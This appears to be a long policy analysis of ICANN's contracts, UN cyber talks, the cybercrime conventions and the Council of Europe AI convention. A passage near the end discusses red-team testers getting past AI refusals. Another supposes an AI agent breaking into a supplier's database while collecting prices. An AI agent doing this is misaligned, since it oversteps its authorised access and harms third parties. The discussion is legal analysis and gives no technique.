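ICANN signs one kind of contract with registries, which keep the records for domain endings, as the American firm Verisign does for .com. It signs another with registrars, which sell domain names to the public. It has no contract with the people who buy the names. Instead, ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2013) requires registrars to make every buyer accept a dozen set terms. For example, buyers must give accurate contact details, and a registrar can cancel the name of anyone who deliberately gives false ones. Customers of a registrar's resellers must accept the same terms.

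ICANN can audit a registrar up to twice a year and chooses any outside auditor, whereas carbon-credit developers chose and paid their own. A senior executive must also certify each year that the registrar has complied. If ICANN ends a registrar's contract for serious misconduct, a sister company that continues the same conduct is also in breach. The contract is weaker on insurance because in 2015 ICANN's Board waived the requirement for at least $500,000 of liability cover.

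Trademark owners benefit most visibly from this chain of contracts. ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999) is part of the agreement that every buyer of a generic name accepts. Suppose a man in Brazil registers a name one letter away from a Danish bank's and copies the bank's login page. The bank complains to an approved body such as the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, and pays $1,500 for one panellist to decide the case. The bank must prove that the name is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the man has no legitimate interest in the name, and that he registered and used it in bad faith. If the panellist agrees, the registrar transfers the name to the bank, unless the man files a lawsuit within ten business days.

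Neither Brazil nor Denmark takes part in this procedure. The panellist can cancel or transfer the name but cannot award damages, so the man keeps whatever he stole. The procedure is still popular, and WIPO received more than 6,000 complaints in 2024.

### Companies vote on their own rules

Registrars must approve most changes to their standard contract. An amendment can pass, for example, if more than half of the registrars that vote support it and those supporters hold two-thirds of all names. To stop the biggest registrars from dominating, ICANN counts each of the four largest as if it were only as large as the fifth.

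Suppose the five largest groups hold 60, 20, 12, 10 and 8 million names, and smaller firms hold 40 million between them. Without a cap, the largest group has 40 percent of the total and could block any amendment alone. Under the cap, each of the five counts as 8 million, so the total falls to 80 million and the largest has 10 percent. Any four of the five could still block an amendment together.

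Registrars also influence ICANN's income. The fixed yearly fee is at most $4,000, and the variable fees need approval from registrars that together pay two-thirds of them.

The companies sometimes accept stricter rules. In December 2022 registries and registrars asked ICANN to negotiate a duty to act on good evidence of abuse such as phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. The chair of the registrars' group wrote in CircleID's *Mitigating DNS Abuse and Safeguarding the Internet* (2023) that this was the first time registries and registrars had voluntarily opened such talks. The duty took effect in April 2024. ICANN (2024) reported that its first two months of enforcement led registrars to suspend 2,528 names and disable 328 phishing websites. That is very few among more than 200 million generic names, though registrars also act on abuse without prompting.

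Registrars generally have 15 days to check the details of a domain name's new owner, mainly by confirming an email address or phone number, but criminals may need the name for much less time. At a meeting in Bali in October 2026, government representatives again recommended that registrars finish the check before a name starts working, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*. The registrars agreed to continue the discussions.

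### What governments' advice is worth

ICANN's Board has 16 voting members. Half come from a nominating committee, and most of the others come from bodies for regional address registries, managers of country-code domains, individual users, and generic domain names. The generic names body writes the policies that bind registries and registrars. Its council has two houses, one for companies under contract with ICANN and one for other businesses and non-commercial users, and a policy needs a majority in both. The companies under contract can therefore block a new policy as well as a contract amendment.

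Governments have a committee with 184 members, but its representative on the Board cannot vote. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) give the lead to the private sector, which they define to include campaigners, engineers, academics and users. The Board must "duly" take governments' advice into account. If the committee adopts advice without formal objection, the Board can reject it only by a 60 percent vote, a rule proposed in ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016). Rejection therefore takes ten of the Board's 16 votes, only one more than a simple majority. The Board must then try to find a solution that both sides accept.

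The extra vote probably matters less than the pressure to avoid open conflict with governments. In 2011 the Board approved the .xxx ending for pornography despite governments' advice. In 2014 it turned down Amazon's application for .amazon after Brazil and Peru objected and the committee advised against it. An independent panel later found that the Board should have examined the merits for itself, and ICANN approved the application in 2019. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* concludes that too much deference to governments can also be harmful.

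### The end of American supervision

For its first 18 years ICANN managed the list under contracts and agreements with the US Department of Commerce. Before Verisign entered any change in the root file, the department checked that ICANN had followed its procedures. The department's role became harder to defend after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Some Republicans in Congress warned that this would give China and Russia control of the internet, and four US states sued to stop it. A judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

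A non-profit association called the Empowered Community replaced the department. Its members are the four bodies mentioned above and the governments' committee. It can remove directors, reject budgets and changes to the bylaws, and inspect ICANN's records. The governments' committee cannot vote when the other members challenge a measure that the Board adopted on governments' advice.

These powers are hard to use. When the users' committee petitioned to reject one amendment, it needed the support of a second body within seven days. No other body supported the petition, and it lapsed without a vote, according to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member*. But the critics' main fear has not come true, and Russia and China still complain that they have too little control.

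### Blocking the sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society, an American non-profit, agreed to sell the registry for .org to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. The registry served more than 10.5 million names, many of them belonging to charities. Its contract required ICANN's written approval for a change of control, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold that approval.

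ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) explains why the Board refused in April 2020 to let Ethos buy the .org registry. The registry would have become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt, taken on for the benefit of the seller and investors. Ethos had never run a registry and did not identify all of its investors. It had offered a legally binding limit on price rises until 2027 and a council that could veto some policy changes, but the registry's own board would have approved the council's members. The Board also did not want ICANN to become responsible for protecting .org's users from the registry.

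Ethos called ICANN's refusal to allow the .org sale a "dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and a former ICANN chair, had favoured the sale. The refusal shows that a contract can protect the public interest when the law does not, as no treaty governs who may own a registry. But ICANN had made the registry more attractive to buyers the year before by removing the cap on .org prices despite thousands of objections.

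ICANN also faced pressure from California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state. He sent ICANN a subpoena in January and a letter in April urging it to reject the sale. He promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits. The Board voted two weeks after the letter, which it described as one factor that did not determine the outcome. That may be true, but approving the sale would have risked a lawsuit from ICANN's regulator.

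### Refusing to disconnect Russia

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Ukrainian deputy prime minister, Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to sanction Russia by revoking the domain endings .ru, .рф and .su, which held more than 5.8 million names, and shutting down root servers in Russia. Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused two days later. He replied that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that acting on one country's request against another would permanently damage trust in the system (quoted in Domain Incite, *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*).

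ICANN also had much less power over .ru than over .org. Country endings belong to national managers, most of whom have not signed anything like a registry contract. ICANN mainly checks that change requests come from the right people in the country, and it had never revoked a country ending. Shutting down the four Russian root servers it controlled would have done little, because other operators' servers would have answered the queries.

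ICANN's strongest reason for refusing to cut off .ru was probably that other countries would have prepared to leave. Russia had already passed a law in 2019 to create its own national version of the domain name system. Every government that feared American or European sanctions would have had a reason to do the same, and the single list that gives ICANN its power might not have survived.

Private companies could act against Russia because they represented only themselves. Two large American internet carriers stopped serving the country. Registrars including GoDaddy and Namecheap imposed what *ICANN bigwigs support sanctions on Russian domains* (Murphy, 2022) calls commercial sanctions. Forty-one digital rights groups warned the US government that cutting Russians off from the internet would also keep accurate news from them.

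### The case for control by governments

Russia has pushed since 2012 to move control of domain names to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which each state has one vote. China has also long called for states to have the leading role. Both see an address system that every country depends on as a matter of public policy, and think governments should set policy for it as equals. In 2022 ITU members chose an American over a Russian as secretary-general by 139 votes to 25, which suggests that few governments wanted Russia to lead the change.

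Many democracies share a narrower objection, that ICANN remains under American law. The .org case showed how much influence a single US state official can have. ICANN has needed American licences to deal with companies in countries under US sanctions. Victims of terrorism also asked US courts to seize Iran's .ir ending to pay their damages, but an appeals court refused in 2016, partly because a seizure would have harmed other people. Defenders answer that ICANN would be subject to some country's courts wherever it was based, and that the Empowered Community can enforce its powers only because California law recognises them. A treaty could give ICANN immunity, as UN agencies have, but its users could then no longer take it to court.

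The charge that industry dominates ICANN is harder to dismiss, because ICANN depends on fees from the companies it regulates, and those companies can block changes to their contracts. In 2026 it accepted applications for new domain endings for the first time since 2012. It received 1,615 at $227,000 each, or about $367 million before discounts and refunds. North American and European applicants filed 85 percent of them, according to TechRadar's *Could .chatgpt and .claude be the next generation of web domains?* (2026). John Carr, an internet safety expert quoted in The Week's *How internet domain addresses are controlled*, attended ICANN meetings for a decade and concluded that the process was "a conspiracy against the public good".

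Carr's description goes too far, since the companies proposed the 2024 abuse rules and ICANN blocked a billion-dollar sale. Governments and others can object to the new applications until March 2027. But ICANN's openness mostly helps those who can pay people to attend. Only 67 of the 184 governments on the committee were represented in Bali.

### The UN review of December 2025

The United Nations reviewed the wider dispute in December 2025, twenty years after the World Summit on the Information Society. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which governments adopted by consensus on 17 December, declares that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". Multi-stakeholder usually means that governments share control with companies, engineers and campaigners. The resolution also made the Internet Governance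 Forum permanent. This yearly UN meeting is open to all of these groups and discusses policy, but cannot make rules.

Negotiators disagreed until the end about whether the forum should have a separate part for governments. Developing countries complained that governments and industry in richer countries increasingly made the decisions that affected them, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). The compromise was a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders", but the text does not explain how it will work. The resolution also reaffirmed the summit's 2005 agreement, under which public policy on the internet is the sovereign right of states. Neither side gave up its position, and ICANN's contracts did not change. The next review is due in 2035.

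### Is there a gate for AI?

ICANN may soon have contracts with some of the main AI developers. OpenAI has applied for 15 domain endings, including .chatgpt, and Anthropic has applied for .claude and .anthropic. Successful applicants become registries for their endings and sign ICANN's terms. But ICANN's bylaws forbid it to regulate the services that use internet names or the content they carry. It could therefore require OpenAI to act against a phishing site at a .chatgpt address, but not to run safety tests on ChatGPT.

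Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are a more promising point of control. A cloud contract could require customers to prove their identity, report large training runs, accept audits and pass the same terms on to anyone they resell to. The US Commerce Department proposed part of this in January 2024, in a draft rule requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those training powerful models. A cloud company can also cut off a customer without waiting for a court.

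A registry that leaves ICANN's list loses its visitors, but an AI developer that moves to another cloud company may pay more and still end up with the same model. Some of the largest developers, such as Google and Meta, also train models in their own data centres, so under a cloud contract Google would supervise itself. Three American companies have about 60 percent of the cloud market, and China has its own cloud companies. Other governments would have even more reason to object to American control than they do with ICANN, which at least gives them a committee. Developers would find it harder to avoid controls on chips, whose export governments already restrict.

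A cloud company also sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but not what the customer's model can do. To find out, it would have to examine data that customers pay it to keep private. Like an auditor, it could confirm who the customer is and how much computing power they used, but not judge whether their model is safe.

Websites that host open-weight models, such as Hugging Face, could reach small developers that a treaty would probably miss. They could require uploaders to identify themselves, require published test results and remove models that break the rules. But removing a model would be less effective than suspending a domain name, which stops the name from working for everyone. Downloaded copies of the model would stay in use, and the developer could post it on another site the same day.

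Cloud or hosting companies that agreed on strict terms among themselves would face the same antitrust risk as the net-zero banks, so it would be safer to put the terms in a national law that covers every provider. Providers would then pass the rule on to customers by contract, as registrars do, but its authority would come from the state. Governments should also keep control of later changes, because if providers voted on their own terms as registrars do, a few large ones could block changes that would lose them business.

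## Cyber security talks and cybercrime treaties

Companies have no vote in the United Nations talks on how states should behave in cyberspace, and any one government can shut them out of the formal meetings, whereas the companies that sell internet addresses can vote on many of their own rules. Cybercrime treaties affect companies and individuals much more directly. They require states to outlaw hacking, sometimes in words broad enough to cover people who break into a system only to show that it is unsafe.

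### One objection is enough

The UN talks began in 2004 among small groups of government experts and opened to every member state in 2019. They have produced voluntary norms, for example that a state should not knowingly let hackers use its territory for attacks abroad. Governments kept most outside organisations out of the formal sessions of the first open working group. The second group, which ran from 2021 to 2025, could not adopt a programme of work at its opening meeting because its members disagreed about these organisations' access. They did not settle the dispute until April 2022, when the chair proposed a compromise. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026) gives a full history.

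Under the compromise, organisations that already had consultative status at the UN could attend. Any other company, university or campaign group had to apply, and a single state could block it. The rules encouraged states to object "judiciously" and invited them to tell the chair why, but did not oblige them to. An admitted organisation could sit in the formal sessions, speak at a meeting set aside for outsiders and send written comments.

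Eighty-six organisations applied to take part in the talks in 2022 and states blocked 32 of them, according to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. Saalman's *Developments in governance of cyberspace and the impact of the war* records that Russia blocked 27. They included the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which represents about 150 technology companies. Microsoft and FIRST, an association of specialists who repair computer systems after an attack, also failed to get in. Ukraine objected to a handful of Russian applicants, including the security company Kaspersky and a Moscow university that trains diplomats.

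Ukraine explained that the groups it rejected had ties to the Russian government, while Russia gave no reasons at the July session (Pytlak (2022), in *Cyber Peace & Security Monitor, Vol. 2, No. 7*). That December, a statement by the Russian Federation (2022) accused some supposedly independent experts of carrying out "political orders" and complained that other countries rejected Russian groups merely for being Russian. That complaint has some merit, because Ukraine's explanation fits the university, which the foreign ministry runs, better than it fits Kaspersky, a private company.

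In July 2025 governments agreed to replace the working group with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, and kept the rule that lets a single state block an organisation's accreditation. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, accreditation now lasts for a five-year cycle, and the chair can spend up to three months trying to persuade an objecting state to change its position. If that fails, the organisation can be admitted only by a consensus of all members, including the objecting state. Accredited organisations may speak in sessions set aside for them, and after governments if time allows. Their contributions must be "apolitical", and only states negotiate and decide.

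In 2026, states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part in the UN's cyber security talks, or 54 percent, up from 37 percent in 2022. Russia alone objected to 43 (Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*). Both writers belong to blocked organisations. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Всемирный механизм в действии* that Moscow had rejected groups whose earlier assessments it considered politicised, and that European states had again rejected some Russian groups.

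Blocked organisations can still take part in the Mechanism's two informal working groups, which will first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, because objections do not apply there. More than 30 organisations and experts, including Microsoft and FIRST, insisted on this in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). But governments negotiate the texts in the formal meetings. Hakmeh and Kaspar think poorer countries lose most from the objection rule, because a rich government can consult its own technology companies at home. That seems right, and it also means that the rule hurts Microsoft much less than it hurts a small research group, since Microsoft can brief American diplomats at any time.

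Russia has a serious argument, although it has left its objections unexplained. At the July 2026 meeting its delegate asked the Mechanism to discuss the "militarisation of the private sector", meaning technology companies that present themselves as neutral while working for their countries' armies and intelligence services. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Amazon helped the Ukrainian government move data out of Russia's reach, and Microsoft took over internet domains that Russian hackers were using. Russian diplomats could hardly see these companies as disinterested experts. Any AI developer with defence contracts would face the same objection in treaty talks.

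The Mechanism's rules state that they set no precedent for other UN processes. But in November 2026, Russia held up a conference on autonomous weapons by objecting to observers including the European Union and campaign groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Under the climate convention, a third of the parties must object to keep an observer out. Russia could not have blocked 43 organisations alone under that rule, and AI negotiators who want outside experts present would benefit from copying it.

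### The Budapest Convention

The working groups' norms are not binding, and companies that want a part in setting such norms have had to look outside the UN, for instance to the Paris Call of 2018, which they could sign alongside governments. The Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, is binding and affects what people can go to prison for. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join its convention. The United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria have joined, and Rwanda became the 78th party in January 2025 (Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025)), but Russia never joined.

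The convention requires each party to make certain acts crimes in its own law, including breaking into a computer system, intercepting private data, damaging data, disrupting a system, and making or selling tools for any of these. Each party must also give its police powers such as ordering a company to preserve evidence, and must help other parties' investigators.

Under Article 12, parties must also make companies liable. Suppose a salesman at a software firm breaks into a competitor's customer database. The firm is liable if a director told him to do it for the firm's benefit. It is also liable if no director knew but poor supervision by a director made the break-in possible. In either case, the salesman can still go to prison. The penalty for the firm may be criminal, civil or administrative, so a country whose law does not hold companies criminally liable can impose a civil or administrative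 fine instead.

### From treaty text to a verdict

Article 2 obliges each party to make it a crime to access a computer system intentionally and "without right". A party may narrow the offence, for example to cover only people who get past a security measure, or only those who intend to obtain data or have some other dishonest intent.

Section 202a of Germany's criminal code used to apply only to people who obtained protected data. In 2007, before Germany ratified the convention, its parliament rewrote the section so that gaining access was enough, even if the intruder copied nothing. Of the extra conditions the convention allows, parliament required the intruder to overcome a security measure but did not require dishonest intent. The maximum sentence is three years.

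In 2021 a freelance programmer investigating a fault in a German retailer's software found a readable password in the program. The password opened a database with details of about 700,000 customers of many shops. The flaw became public, the software company complained to the police, and officers searched his premises. A local court in Jülich refused to try him because it did not consider the data specially protected, but a higher court in Aachen disagreed and sent the case back. In January 2024 the Jülich court fined him €3,000, and the Aachen court upheld the verdict that November.

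The programmer's motive could reduce his sentence but could not get him acquitted, because parliament had not made dishonest intent a requirement of the offence. The convention would have allowed Germany to require it. In November 2024 the German justice ministry published a draft law to exempt security researchers, but the governing coalition collapsed within days.

The convention also deals with hackers abroad. Suppose a Brazilian in São Paulo breaks into a German company's computers. Germany can ask for his extradition because the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison in both countries, as the convention requires. Brazil does not extradite its native-born citizens, but if Germany asks, Brazil must put the case to its own prosecutors. They must treat it like any comparable Brazilian case, so they may drop it.

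If the hacker lives in Russia, the convention gives Germany no such claim. Russia does sometimes cooperate. In January 2022, after requests from the United States, its security service arrested 14 alleged members of REvil, a gang that locked victims' computers and demanded ransoms. Some observers thought Moscow hoped to soften the American reaction to its invasion of Ukraine, which began a few weeks later.

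### Asking a foreign company directly

Police who need evidence from a company in another country have traditionally had to send a request through that country's government, and an answer can take many months. The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, lets them ask the company directly.

Suppose police in Portugal are investigating a fake bank website whose name came from a registrar in Japan, and both countries have joined the protocol. Under Article 6, the police can ask the registrar who bought the name. Japanese law must allow the registrar to answer but need not require it to. The buyer's details lead to an account at a Japanese hosting company. Under Article 7, the police can order that company to reveal the account holder's identity, address and means of payment. They cannot use the order to get emails or files.

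If the hosting company has not answered after 30 days, the Portuguese police have to turn to the Japanese authorities, who alone can compel it. So the protocol lets police send orders directly to foreign companies but leaves enforcement to the state where the company operates. A state can require the foreign police to notify it of each order, or opt out of Article 7 altogether. Privacy groups object that an order may never come before a judge in the company's own country, so it would fall to the company's lawyers to spot an abusive one. Governments have been slow to join. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and only Serbia and Japan had ratified it by the end of 2024.

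### The UN convention signed in Hanoi

Russia had long objected that the Budapest Convention let foreign police intrude on its sovereignty, and it pressed for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted one, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, on 24 December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of EU members, but the United States had not (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Only three had ratified the treaty, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam.

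Much of the UN text follows the Budapest Convention closely, but its clause on companies, Article 18, is looser. It requires each party to make companies liable for taking part in the listed crimes, with effective penalties that include fines, but only so far as this is consistent with the party's own legal principles. It does not specify whose acts count as the company's and has no equivalent of the Budapest rule on poor supervision. Vietnam declared when it ratified that it would prosecute companies only where its criminal code already allows this and would otherwise use civil or administrative penalties. A company could therefore face quite different consequences for the same conduct in two countries that have joined.

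Outside organisations had better access to the cybercrime treaty negotiations than to the cyber security talks. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord had a head of delegation, Nick Ashton-Hart, but did not get the text it wanted. Ashton-Hart told the Lawfare podcast that the evidence investigators want is in private hands, and asked how much cooperation governments could expect after adopting a text that companies had told them was harmful.

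### Would the convention make testing a crime?

Security researchers look for weaknesses in computer systems so that someone can fix them before criminals find them. Some work under contract, but others test systems without asking, and the owners may object. The American digital rights group EFF (2024) lists several people who got into trouble this way. Boston's transit authority sued three students in 2008 over a planned talk about flaws in its fare system. Argentina prosecuted the programmer Joaquín Sorianello in 2015 for demonstrating a weakness in election software, although the government concluded that he had meant no harm.

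EFF wrote to the UN negotiators on behalf of 124 signatories, who wanted access to count as unauthorised only when someone bypasses an effective security measure. They also wanted every hacking offence to require a clear intent to steal or do harm, and an explicit exemption for good-faith research and public-interest journalism. The negotiators made none of these compulsory. Article 7 of the convention, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), requires parties to outlaw intentional access "without right" but lets them choose whether to require dishonest intent, as the Budapest Convention does.

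Critics also worried about pressure on employees. Article 28 of the UN cybercrime convention lets authorities order a person who knows how a system works to provide the information needed to search it. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned that governments could force skilled staff to break security systems, according to the Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime*. EFF feared that police would go to an engineer without the employer's knowledge.

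The other worry is that the treaty also covers electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which it defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government could set such a sentence for insulting the president and then ask another country for a critic's emails. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that abusive governments already use spyware and digital evidence against journalists, dissidents and whistleblowers abroad.

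Defenders of the convention can cite several protections for rights and for security researchers. The European Commission says it "ensures stronger protection of fundamental rights", according to CEPA, a think tank critical of the convention. Article 6 forbids reading it as permission to suppress freedom of expression, and a party may refuse a request for evidence if it has good grounds to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. Just Security credits a coalition of democracies with keeping out the speech offences that Russia, China and Iran wanted. Article 11 outlaws making or possessing hacking tools for criminal use, but exempts tools used for other purposes, "such as for the authorized testing or protection" of a system. Another clause encourages governments to recognise the contribution of legitimate security researchers.

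These answers address journalism and politics better than testing. The example in Article 11 is authorised testing, but the prosecutions that worry researchers mostly involve unauthorised tests. If unauthorised access is itself a crime, a tool built for it may look like a criminal's tool. CyberScoop pointed out that the clause on recognition applies only as far as national law permits and requires no legal protection. Democracies have had almost the same wording in the Budapest Convention for more than 20 years, but the German programmer was convicted under one of the laws that implement it.

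The options each parliament chooses matter most. Azerbaijan has narrowed the UN treaty's hacking offence to people who get past a security measure to obtain data or with some other dishonest or criminal intent, which is close to what EFF asked for. But Azerbaijan also jails journalists, so a well-drafted hacking law evidently does little to protect people from a government that can use other charges.

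Some countries have gone further in their own law. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, though companies can still sue. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 so that researchers commit no crime if they are looking only for weaknesses, report them promptly, avoid disrupting the system and take no more data than they need. A treaty could require every party to adopt a rule like Portugal's, but neither cybercrime convention does.

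### Crimes for AI developers, protection for AI testers

The Budapest model is attractive for AI because an engineer who would ignore an international code of conduct may take the prospect of prison seriously. Both conventions already cover some of the conduct that worries governments. For example, stealing a developer's unreleased model from its servers is illegal access under both. Some proposals go much further and would make certain kinds of AI research a crime.

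Governments are already discussing AI offences. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol that adds crimes to the Hanoi convention. China wants to outlaw the deliberate spreading of false information with AI. It also wants to be able to hold companies liable for providing technical support or payment services if they "should have known" that criminals were using them. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, along with almost any other intentional unlawful act that does substantial harm through a computer system. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that the EU wants any new offence to be narrow and opposes placing treaty duties directly on non-governmental actors. The EU's position is better, because a rule against false information would let a government prosecute anyone who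 contradicts it, and a "should have known" test would give companies good reason to drop any customer who looked unusual, including a researcher running strange experiments.

Outside researchers who test AI models are especially exposed to broadly defined offences because their work resembles misuse. To find out whether a model will help someone make a poison, a tester has to ask it to, then try to get round its refusals. Many developers' terms of service forbid this. In March 2024 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. That October the US Copyright Office declined to exempt such testing from the law against bypassing digital locks, because it concluded that the testers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms.

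It is unclear whether talking a chatbot out of its safety rules counts as access "without right". A paying customer is entitled to use the system, though not in that way. American courts have become reluctant to treat a breach of terms of service as hacking, but courts elsewhere could decide otherwise. The uncertainty can be enough to stop research, since a university's lawyers may well advise against a project with even a small chance of prosecution.

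The natural remedy is to require an intention to cause harm, as EFF proposed for hacking. For AI, that would protect testers but also excuse developers. People mostly fear that a large AI company will cause a disaster through haste or carelessness rather than on purpose, so the rule would not cover a company that skipped its safety tests. A treaty would therefore probably need different standards for testers and developers. An outside tester should be guilty only if they meant to do harm, while a developer's senior staff could be guilty of recklessly releasing a model without the required tests, or of lying to a regulator about the results. The Budapest rule on poor supervision could make the company liable as well.

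An exemption for testers should not depend on the developer's permission, because a developer has the most reason to refuse the tests that would embarrass it. Portugal's conditions are a sensible template, but they pose a difficulty for open-weight models. When a researcher reports a flaw in ordinary software, the manufacturer can usually repair it before criminals learn of it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, so publishing a way round its safeguards may help attackers for years. For those models it might be better to require researchers to report dangerous findings to a public authority before publishing them. The authority would need a deadline, or a government could use the rule to hide bad news about its own companies.

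Better drafting of the testers' exemption would not close another gap in criminal law. Under both conventions, the hacking offences cover only intentional acts. Suppose a company gives an AI agent an innocent task, such as collecting prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's database to finish it. The employee who set the task did not intend a break-in, and may not have known that one was possible. If no person has committed the crime, the Budapest rule on company liability does not apply either, because it requires a crime by someone in the company or under its authority. The supplier could still sue, if its national law allows, but a treaty that relied on criminal law alone would leave the company unpunished.

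## The Council of Europe's AI convention and private developers

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, also produced the first binding treaty on AI. Its member governments adopted the text, formally a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. The hardest dispute in the talks was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. Under the compromise, every state that joins must address the risks that companies create but can choose how.

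The convention covers AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets welfare payments. It does not regulate AI technology as such, and it was not written mainly to address runaway systems or AI-made weapons.

### Observers and drafters

The negotiating committee met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. Council of Europe members and the EU took part, along with non-member governments including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. According to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry also took part as observers. The observers could submit written proposals and argue for them in the plenary meetings.

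Governments negotiated in a separate drafting group, which met before each plenary and admitted only potential parties. Even the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly could not attend. The assembly's rapporteur, the Icelandic politician Ævarsdóttir, wrote in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the drafting group reached the final compromise on companies too late for the plenary to debate it properly.

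The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended the secrecy by arguing that delegates must be able to take positions without seeing them quoted in public. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) writes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the Council has negotiated its treaties this way for decades. Observers had a fair chance to comment on the text, but they could see very little of why it changed. The official record of what each state asked for is still closed, so it is hard to show who wanted a particular change, let alone whether a company had lobbied for it.

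### What changed between the drafts

The committee published several drafts, which Stoyanova compared. The first, from June 2022, applied to AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It distinguished the providers, users and "subjects" of an AI system, and gave subjects the right to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision, and to know that they were dealing with a machine. A revised version in early 2023 was much the same.

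The July 2023 draft dropped the three terms, the equal treatment of companies and most of the specific rights. It still gave people a right to know that they are interacting with AI and, where appropriate, an option to deal with a human instead. The final treaty contains neither and asks states only to seek to ensure, as the context allows, that people are notified.

Stoyanova concludes that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection, and that the final treaty regulates private actors only indirectly, through the duties of states. The treaty differs slightly less from the early drafts than this suggests, because most countries would have needed an implementing law to apply those drafts to companies too. The larger loss was that states could no longer be held to the same standard for companies as for their own ministries.

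The dispute over companies continued into 2024. The law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) describes a stalemate at the January meeting. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies unless a state opted its private sector in. The EU wanted it to cover companies unless a state opted out. Both plans let each government decide, but the EU's would have required a government to exempt its companies openly. The American-led group threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies.

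Campaigners responded to this threat in a letter to the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken. They argued that a government worried about its own law should ask for an exception for itself, not ask every other country to give up safeguards. The final text partly meets this objection by letting states apply the full treaty to companies, but it does not restore the individual rights, which were removed for everyone.

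### Article 3, clause by clause

Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the convention to AI activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf" (text from lagen.nu), from a system's design to its retirement. This covers a software company that assesses benefit claims under contract to a ministry and, according to the explanatory report, public procurement. Stoyanova reads the clause as following the general rules on when a private body's conduct counts as the state's own, so a government cannot escape the treaty by outsourcing. She thinks it is debatable when a company acts "on behalf" of a public authority.

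Every other company comes under Article 3(1)(b), which obliges the state to "address risks and impacts" from their AI in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. Each party must declare, when it signs or ratifies, whether it will do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

According to the explanatory report, the duty is binding, but states have flexibility in how they meet it. A state must do more than acknowledge the risks, but it need not pass a new law, and its measures may be administrative or even voluntary. On this reading, a government could rely partly on an industry code of conduct. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so the parties could later take a stricter view. They can also change their declarations at any time, and the drafters expected states that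 begin with the looser option to move on from it.

Ævarsdóttir called the different treatment of companies a "significant loophole", since private firms develop and run many AI systems. She pointed out that the European Court of Human Rights already expects member states to protect people from abuses by private actors. The option of "other appropriate measures" cannot release states from that duty, but it lets them join an AI treaty without explaining how its principles will apply to companies.

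### One developer, two declarations

Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the treaty's obligations to private actors. Ukraine declared that it would take other appropriate measures, but its declaration largely repeats the wording of Article 3 and names none. The full texts of both declarations are in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

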